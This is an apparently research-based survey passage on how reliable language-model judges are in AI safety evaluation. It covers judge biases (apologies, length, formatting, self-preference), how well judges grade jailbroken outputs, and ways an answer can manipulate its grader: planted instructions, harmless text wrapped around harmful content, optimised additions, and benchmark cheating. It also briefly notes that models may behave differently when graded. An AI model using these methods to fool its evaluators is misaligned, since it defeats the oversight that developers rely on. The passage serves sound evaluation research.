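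Order bias seems to have shrunk in the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. But they used ordinary pairs of answers, where length and quality vary together, so their test could have missed a bias toward padded answers.

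Soumik kept the content fixed by having a model expand 50 answers without adding new facts. The right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
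| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five models were also in Norman and colleagues' study, where they looked unbiased. With only fifty pairs, the two negative length scores could easily be chance, but the top two are too large to dismiss. The same judges did recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their size, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

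A common explanation for judges' preference for longer answers is that they learned it from human preference data. AlpacaEval's length correction works for general chat but is riskier for safety evaluation, where an answer's length can contribute to its harm. A refusal may take one sentence, while usable instructions for making a weapon take pages, so correcting for length would remove some of the real difference between them.

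### Formatting and tone

The last column of the table comes from pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code for headings, bullet points and bold text. For most judges, this bias was larger than the bias for length. People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Converting all answers to the same format before judging is simple and should work better.

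Layout can also affect safety verdicts. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a free toolkit from the research organisation RAND that edits answers and checks whether a judge still gives the expected verdict. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using answers to requests from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety. These are the average shares of expected verdicts:

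| Change to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (same item repeated) | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indents (three tests) | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer wording | 77% | 65% |
| Meaning changed so the verdict should flip | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues emphasise that layout did more damage than paraphrasing, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more. They used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so a single item can move a judge's score by 6 to 10 points, and small differences between rows mean little. The last row is the most worrying, because the judges gave the right new verdict only 50% to 63% of the time when an edit should have reversed a safety verdict.

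The toolkit can also edit records of an AI agent's actions. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the planted violation in five of 16 records, and the other three judges each missed two. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of 16 acceptable records, and the others each wrongly flagged one. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge, had the highest average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS.

How confident an answer sounds can also sway a judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers that people had already checked for correctness. The model judges had the reference answer and only needed to say whether each answer was right. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral form, 90% with a confident phrase and 48% with a hedge. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 95%, 94% and 92%, so the larger model was much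 less affected. Human judges ignored the phrases and considered only correctness.

These are old models, but their bias against hedging is bad for safety. A medical chatbot that expresses uncertainty about a dose may be giving the safest answer. If a judge marks that answer down for hedging and the developer trains on those verdicts, the chatbot will learn to sound certain.

### Apologies

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) is the most direct test of how surface features affect safety judgments. It used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had marked which answer in each pair was safer. Eleven judge models from five families did the same task, with "tie" as an option.

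The researchers then changed the answers in one of five ways: adding an apology at the start, adding a fake source, adding a friendly offer of further help at the end, making the wording longer, or swapping the order of the answers. The apology was "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", followed by the original answer in full, so an answer promoting a conspiracy theory still promoted it.

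In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an edited copy of it, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the edited copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all pairs. The second, more realistic test compared answers from two different models. The researchers edited all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. In the order column, a positive number means the judge favoured the first answer.

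| Judge | Agreement with people | Votes changed on rerun | Apology, edited copy | Apology, two models | Order, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 4.2% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 0.1% | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 1.6% | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3.1% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 0.5% | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 5.7% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
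| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 0.9% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 0.3% | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 65% | 0.0% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | 0.7% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | 1.6% | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 98% from apologetic wording alone, is GPT-4 Turbo's result in the first test. It shows that the judge treats an apology as a sign of safety, but it exaggerates the practical effect because the two answers were otherwise identical. When the answers came from different models, the largest apology shift was 15 points. Order bias followed the opposite pattern for GPT-4o, which showed none on near-identical answers but shifted by 15 points on answers from different models. A test that uses only near-identical answers can therefore miss order bias completely.

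The other edits had smaller effects. Longer wording moved win rates by at most about two points in the second test. Fake sources lowered them by up to eight points, and no judge clearly rewarded them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that models usually apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe answers go together. A judge can then match human labels by spotting apologies. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain one, high agreement on that set doesn't show whether the judge recognises harm. This is why agreement with people failed to predict robustness. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement and almost no apology bias, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and a strong bias. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between agreement and the size of the apology bias on edited copies is about +0.5. Eleven judges are too few to conclude that higher agreement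 increases the bias, but the result doesn't support using agreement in place of a robustness test.

Agreement between the judges and the annotators was low, and below 60% for every judge on self-harm. The instructions probably explain part of the disagreement, because the annotators could pick the better-quality answer when both were equally safe, whereas the judges had to call a tie.

Larger models weren't always more robust. The larger models in the Llama, Mistral and Claude families agreed with people more often than the smaller ones, and in the two-model test they were less swayed by apologies. But the larger Llama, Mistral and Command R models were more swayed by the order of the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest apology bias. GPT-4 Turbo was also the least self-consistent, changing 5.7% of its votes on a rerun even at the setting that should make output deterministic. These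 changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than one point.

A small bias of this kind is enough to produce a false ranking. Suppose models A and B give equally safe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, but A apologises in 60% of its answers and B in 20%. When only one answer in a pair has an apology, the judge picks it more often than the other, by a net margin *d*. Counting ties as half a win, A's win rate is

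w = ½ + (d/2) × (0.60 − 0.20)

GPT-4 Turbo's 15-point shift corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.3, so A would win 56% of the comparisons. With a margin of error of about three points, that result would look solid, and A would rank as the safer model. More requests would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, and swapping the order of the answers wouldn't help because the apology moves with the answer. Command R, which favors answers without apologies, would give A about 47% and rank B first.

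Mixed panels can help because judges with opposite biases partly cancel each other out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B by majority vote. It was much more robust than most single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time, though apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. The researchers chose its members using results from the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. They also suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, but didn't test this.

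All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 tests by Norman, Lukassen, Soumik and Dev don't include apologies, so they don't show whether this bias has shrunk along with order bias.

### Self-preference

A judge that often votes for its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models wrote answers and judged them. For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria an answer had failed, and calculated

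ratio = share of its own failures the judge passed / share of unrelated models' failures it passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 judges were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, most were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake, but those mistakes were heavily concentrated in its judgments of its own work.

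Pombal and colleagues tested the objection that GPT-5's failures are subtler and would fool any judge. They grouped the code by how hard it was for all 12 judges. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and dropped to zero in the easiest.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make the stronger objection that a model that gets a question wrong may not know enough to judge any answer to it. For questions the judge had failed, they compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this adjustment. Their judges were mostly older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

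Even if the other 90% isn't favouritism, it can still distort a ranking. A judge's own wrong answers are all on questions that were too hard for it, while many of a different model's wrong answers are on questions the judge can answer. The judge will therefore miss more of its own mistakes even if it doesn't prefer its own answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer won't fix this, but using a judge with different weaknesses might.

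Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, as their own writing tends to be. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was more strongly linked to a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

Self-preference is large enough to matter on HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points above the reference on a 100-point scale, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points above. Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not doctors, so part of GPT-5's difference could come from cases where it was right and the others were wrong. Still, four points could change the order of leading models. Self-preference was stronger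 on criteria that penalise bad behaviour and on those about emergency referrals, which are especially important for safety.

Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges used rubrics than when they compared answers in pairs, so scoring against specific criteria is a partial remedy. A panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it. The further reduction came mainly from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families. Dropping criteria on which judges disagreed also helped, but in a safety test those criteria may cover the difficult cases that most need checking.

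### Reasoning judges and cheaper judges

Judges that reason before answering are usually harder to sway with surface features. On difficult chat questions, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found them 5 to 12 points more consistent than the same kind of model without reasoning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports lower bias in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. It also finds that high accuracy on unedited answers doesn't guarantee robustness. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models have their own bias toward text that merely looks like reasoning.

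Reasoning is less effective against self-preference. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when models reasoned for longer on the instruction-following test, and Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped some judges and made others worse. This makes sense if self-preference comes partly from missing knowledge, since a judge can repeat the same mistake while reasoning about an answer.

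The older biases may also return as developers look for cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which output a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models in the study and more consistent when they repeat a judgment. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

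## How reliable are safety judges when the models they grade are under attack?

Safety testers ask a model for something harmful to see whether it refuses. They also try *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks change what the answers look like. Some answers are half gibberish, some put the harmful part inside a story, and some sound cooperative but never provide what was requested. A judge that grades ordinary answers well may grade these badly. This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the outputs people tested a judge on and the outputs it later grades.

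### Four common judges

For *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to decide whether an output carries out a particular harmful act. Failed attempts count, such as buggy code for secretly recording someone's typing, because the researchers wanted to separate a model's willingness from its ability. The classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 outputs from models under many kinds of attack. But the researchers also used these outputs to tune the prompts for GPT-4, which supplied the classifier's training labels, so the 93.2% figure is probably slightly too high.

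Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) is Meta's 7-billion-parameter judge. It receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. A developer can change the policy by editing the list. Meta's own red team labeled about 14,000 prompts and responses, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. On the test responses, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.953. This measure summarizes how precise a judge remains as it catches more of the unsafe outputs, and guessing would have scored about 0.5. The result shows that Llama Guard learned Meta's policy as Meta's red team applied it.

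In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name to detect harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals, and included jailbreaks in its training data. When they used it to filter one chatbot's traffic, the attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, as judged by GPT-4.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much an answer would actually help an attacker. Their judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

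score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If an answer isn't a refusal and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness, its score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. The researchers also trained a small model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, to predict the score directly.

Five hired labelers graded 1,361 answers that Souly and colleagues had obtained with 17 jailbreaks. The small model's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier. A simple search for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39, meaning its ranking tended to run opposite to the human one. The small model's average error was 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, but it was 0.24 on answers that people scored above zero. The low overall error therefore comes largely from answers that were plainly useless to an attacker.

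A 2024 study by Rao and colleagues already gave reason to doubt how reliably judges grade models under attack. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 responses, some to plain requests and some to jailbreaks. The table shows several judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for recognising harmful responses.

| Judge | F1, plain requests | F1, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66.7 | 25.8 |
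| Llama Guard 2 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| HarmBench classifier | 50.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
| WildGuard | 81.5 | 68.4 |

F1 also falls when harmful responses are rarer, so some of the decline may come from the mix of items. But the mix can't explain why Llama Guard lost 41 points and GPT-4 lost 8 on the same responses. The annotators themselves reached only moderate agreement on whether a response was harmful, with a kappa of 0.50.

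### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, concluded that judges grading attacked models do, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. They describe three kinds of distribution shift. In *attack shift*, the attack distorts the text the judge reads. In *model shift*, a judge validated on one model's answers grades another model with a different style. In *data shift*, the subject matter changes, and subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

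To study all three together, the researchers took 100 of HarmBench's requests and used them on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five types of attack:

- Direct prompting, which sends the plain request and samples several answers.
- GCG, which optimises a string of text added to the prompt.
- GCG-REINFORCE, which does the same but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
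- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt.
- Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request.

Most of the resulting answers were refusals, so to avoid paying people to read them all, the researchers first ran the small StrongREJECT model and kept only answers that scored above 0.5. People then labeled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted scores of 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher as harmful. They did 2,370 of the labels themselves and hired labelers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labelers' assignments, they agreed on whether the answer was harmful in 95% of them.

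They used these labels to test four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 answers, balanced so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct prompts and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Average accuracy across all the judges was 57% according to the paper's main text and 53% according to a figure caption.

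The AUC measures how well a judge separates harmful from harmless answers across every possible cut-off, so it indicates whether a better cut-off could have helped. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers calculated AUCs ranging from 0.48 under the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 under GCG. At 0.48, JailJudge was no better than chance at ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one.

The same attack may produce outputs that are especially hard to judge on one model but relatively easy to judge on another, so a developer can't measure a judge's accuracy on an attack once and reuse the figure for every model.

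Schwinn and colleagues also found that neither human harm ratings nor the judges' accuracy clearly rose as attacks progressed. They suggest that attacks mainly break down a model's refusal and don't make the resulting content more harmful. This is hard to confirm because they had already filtered out most refusals, including those from the early steps.

### Many tries, many false alarms

Testers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting answers. A small false positive rate matters little when there is one answer per request, but it can determine the result of a Best-of-N attack, because false alarms add up as they do in OpenAI's 100-attack test, but over far more answers. A judge that wrongly flags only one safe answer in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers, so the attack would count as successful even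 though the model had done nothing harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues call this *implicit judge hacking* because nobody set out to fool the judge. GCG-REINFORCE is more direct. It searches for prompts that lead the judge to return the verdict "harmful", and it may find some that only exploit the judge's mistakes.

Their correction is

corrected attack success = reported attack success × precision

with precision measured against human labels. Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 90% with a precision of 0.3, and another has 60% with a precision of 0.7. The corrected rates are 27% and 42%, so the order reverses. Something similar happened in the researchers' main example, where Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

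But multiplying by precision can overcorrect, because it treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged answer. An attacker with several flagged answers needs only one that is really harmful. If precision is 0.22 and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The true probability is probably lower than 71%, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may misread the others for the same reason.

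The correction also does nothing about missed harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general models on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set. People had labeled 45% of them harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply these success rates:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
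| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier but moves the estimate further from the truth for the other three. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms and leaves only the harmful answers the judge found, so the result is always the true rate times recall. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the general models, and better wording might have improved their recall.

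Other small judges fail in the same direction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges that sorted answers into refusal, evasion and compliance. One agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of the answers but still under-reported successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because it labeled compliant answers as evasive, especially when the attack used a fictional or past-tense framing. On a second set of answers, all of these small judges reported no compliance, while larger judges and people found plenty. Testers can spot this failure at no extra cost by counting how often the judge uses each label. If "compliance" almost never appears, someone should read the answers.

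### When the judges agree

If one judge is unreliable, a natural response is to use several and trust the cases where they agree. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, for example, studied Best-of-N attacks on small open models and repeated part of the analysis counting an answer as harmful only if two judges both flagged it. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a *concordance score*. If a share *p* of the judges call an answer harmful, the score is 1 minus the entropy of their votes:

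S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

*Entropy* measures how mixed the votes are. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. With three judges voting "harmful" and one voting "safe", *p* is 0.75 and

H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81

so the concordance score is 0.19. A panel of four can therefore produce only three scores: 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.19 for three against one, and 0 for a tie. A single dissenting judge costs most of the score.

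On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels, so strong agreement among them did not reliably mean that they were right. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

The original HarmBench work had already shown signs of shared mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier, using a different base model and half of the training data, so that attack developers would not optimise against the judge that gave the final grades. The main classifier made 41 errors on the validation set, and the second made 26 of the same ones. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about four. Mazeika and colleagues considered the two distinct enough for their purpose, but a tester could not rely on one to catch the other's mistakes.

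Schwinn and colleagues turned the shared mistakes into a test set for future judges. *JudgeStressTest* contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right. To check that such answers are hard for judges in general, they selected answers using three judges and tested the fourth. One judge was right on 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong, far below guessing. Any judge will score poorly on a set selected this way, so a score on JudgeStressTest is useful for comparing judges but is a poor guide to how often a judge errs in normal use.

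Their other dataset, *ReliableBench*, keeps the 41 requests whose answers the judges graded most accurately. This raises average accuracy to 70%, which still means that three verdicts in ten are wrong. Accuracy on new answers may be lower, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels that produced the 70%. Also, if testers drop propaganda requests because the answers are hard to judge, a model can become worse at refusing them without any change in its score.

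### Is it really a coin flip?

Accuracy was near chance on the answers that people labeled, but those answers were unusually hard because every one had already scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT. This filter removed the obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and kept only the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had scored too high. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers from an attacked model are plain refusals that a judge grades correctly, and the judge is right on 57 of the other 100, its accuracy is 57% on the hard cases and 95.7% overall. The same judge could therefore reach HarmBench's 93% on one set of answers and near-chance accuracy on another.

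The set includes only answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, so it is suitable for estimating StrongREJECT's own false alarms. A tester would count all of these answers as successful attacks, and the human labels show how many really were. People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, so nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. Schwinn and colleagues swap the percentages, printing 78% for the harmful answers and 22% for the harmless ones, and wrongly describe the set as relatively balanced. The share of wrong flags depends on the mix of attacks, because methods that generate thousands of answers create more chances for false alarms, so it doesn't measure StrongREJECT's precision in general.

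The labels recorded whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work. HarmBench uses the same standard, which makes sense for testing refusals but doesn't separate dangerous answers from harmful-sounding but useless ones. This standard can't easily explain StrongREJECT's false alarms, because an answer specific and convincing enough to help an attacker should also count as compliance. Definitions may matter more for Llama Guard 3, which checks whether a response breaks a content policy, because a response can do that without complying with the request.

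The study largely leaves out harmful answers that the judges missed, because nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT scored below 0.5. The true attack success rate could therefore be higher than the corrected one, possibly by a lot. All four tested judges also date from 2024, and none is a frontier model.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides the best evidence against the headline finding. It compares six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled answers from attacked models. One set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals. The HarmBench classifier judged 88.3% of them correctly, and StrongREJECT 89.5%. The most accurate method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. It judged 92.3% correctly.

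The second set, JailMeter-Eva, is a closer comparison with the data on which judges performed near chance. It contains 330 answers and no refusals, and people labeled 73 of the answers (22%) as successful jailbreaks, the same share as in Schwinn and colleagues' data. A judge that labeled every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time, but StrongREJECT was right on 93.0% of the answers and JADES on 95.2%. So removing refusals isn't enough to reduce judges to chance.

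Other differences between the studies could also explain the gap. Mu ran StrongREJECT's full rubric on a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026, whereas Schwinn and colleagues filtered with the 2-billion-parameter version. All of JailMeter-Eva's answers came from one fairly capable model, GPT-4o mini, and nobody had selected them for fooling a judge. The data behind the coin-flip result included answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and from attacks that sample thousands of times. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference contributed. Mu's results may also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because each test set came from researchers who had proposed one of the six. For instance, JADES and JailbreakQR came from the same researchers, although JADES also ranked first on the other test set.

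The two studies agree about Best-of-N more than their main figures suggest. A judge that is right about 95% of single answers can still be useless for deciding whether any of 100 answers is harmful. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks. If an attack produced 100 answers to one request, all of them failures, and the judge's errors were independent, JADES would flag at least one with probability 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or 98%.

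### Claims that a model or defence is safer

A fair comparison of two models needs a judge that makes similar errors on both. The errors may differ when one model has a new defence, because the defence may change the style of its answers as well as how harmful they are. Suppose a model complies with 40% of attacks, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The reported attack success rate is 39%. Now suppose a defence makes the model add caveats but leaves the compliance rate at 40%. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers in this new style, the reported rate drops to 23%, and the developer would report a large improvement even though the model complies just as often. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changes in style could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24.

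Schwinn and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the size of this effect in published comparisons is still uncertain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and inconsistent methods can also make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly, even before a judge grades the answers.

Reporting results from several judges is an easy precaution. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a new defence, found that different judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, so it reported results from more than one. If a defence helps under every judge, its apparent benefit is less likely to come from one judge's quirks, though it could still come from mistakes that all of them share.

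Human labels are better if they cover each combination of model and attack. By labeling 100 flagged answers for each combination, a tester can estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. Four models and five attacks would require 2,000 labels, which a company deciding whether to release a model can afford. Checking for missed harm is harder because, if 2% of the unflagged answers are harmful, a sample of 100 will contain only about two of them.

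In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI checked the automated judge behind their leaderboard of frontier models against human labels and broke down its errors by model and subject area. Their work illustrates why missed harm and false alarms need separate checks.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In a random search, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. False alarms by the judge are unlikely to explain the results for Grok and Gemini, because a jailbreak that worked on 20% of requests would count as universal only if the judge wrongly flagged more than two thirds of the safe answers.

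A finding of zero universal jailbreaks is less reliable. Suppose a judge missed a quarter of the harmful answers, spread evenly, and raised no false alarms. A jailbreak that actually worked on 95% of requests would then have a measured rate of 71% and wouldn't count as universal. When experts chose the combinations of techniques, ten biology jailbreaks counted as universal for the older Grok 4.3 and none did for Grok 4.5. xAI may well have fixed the weakness, but someone should read the answers from any jailbreaks that fell just short of the threshold before concluding that it did.

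## Can an output manipulate the judge that grades it?

An answer can sometimes manipulate a model judge into giving it a better mark, which can't happen with a program that checks multiple-choice answers against an answer key. The judge processes its instructions, the rubric and the answer as a single stream of text, and any labels marking where the answer begins and ends are part of that stream. Companies train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in the material they process. This makes manipulation harder, but it is a learned tendency and doesn't fully separate the instructions from the answer being graded.

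An answer can affect its own grade in two ways. It can contain text that acts as an instruction to the judge, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. It can also mislead the judge, as apologies did with many of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. Anyone who knows about this unintended bias can exploit it to influence a grade.

Pressure to exploit a judge comes from three sources. Developers may tune a model to score well on a benchmark. Training may reward whatever text the judge scores highly, even if nobody intended the model to learn to produce it. A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being graded.

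### Harmless text around a harmful answer

*Know Thy Judge* tested how much safety judges' verdicts change when answers are altered without becoming safer. Eiras and colleagues gave four judges 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. In one test, a language model first retold the answers as stories. A person who labeled the stories without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with all the original labels, so the retelling had not removed the harm. In another test, the researchers added harmless text before and after each answer. The table shows the false negative rates.

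| Judge | Original answers | Retold as stories | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original answers but the worst when harmless text surrounded them, because it then called every answer safe. The HarmBench classifier was instead weak on answers written as stories, where it missed three times as many harmful ones. The surrounding text made no difference to it, but in a further test, a much longer addition made it miss 94% of the harmful answers.

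With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, and the classifier's true miss rate on stories could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. WildGuard missed all 50, which the small sample can't explain, because that result implies a true miss rate of at least about 93% on answers like these.

Text that simply asked for a "safe" verdict raised the miss rate of the four specialised judges by at most two percentage points. A general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters was more vulnerable. The specialised judges probably resist such requests because they were trained to output a label and little else. But a judge that ignores instructions in an answer can still miss the harm in it.

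The researchers edited the answers themselves. They argue that a malicious developer or a jailbreak could make a model produce such text, but they didn't test whether a jailbreak can.

Gao ran a similar test with the HarmBench classifier and three small general models. Harmless framing reversed only 3.4% of the classifier's correct "harmful" verdicts, but between 57% and 100% of the general models'. Two annotators checked 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed and found all 80 still harmful. Gao therefore recommends dedicated classifiers over general models, but WildGuard is also a dedicated classifier, so the value of this advice depends on which one a tester picks. The HarmBench classifier's weights are also public, and Gao used them to compute additions that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

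### Developers and benchmarks

High benchmark scores help developers promote a new model, which gives them a reason to exploit the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) presents a null model, designed to return the same text to every question, that reached the top of the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Developers can also exploit a judge by accident. When they pick the highest-scoring of many chatbot versions, they select for anything the judge overrates, as best-of-n does with a reward model.

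Other judges have similar weaknesses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test system called RobustJudge and used it to test 15 manipulations. The strongest raised the scores of deliberately bad translations about 95% of the time, counting even small rises, and made judges fail to prefer a good translation in about half of comparisons. The results depended heavily on the prompt template. Under one manipulation, the same judge failed in 38% of comparisons with one template and 96% with another.

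### Training against a judge

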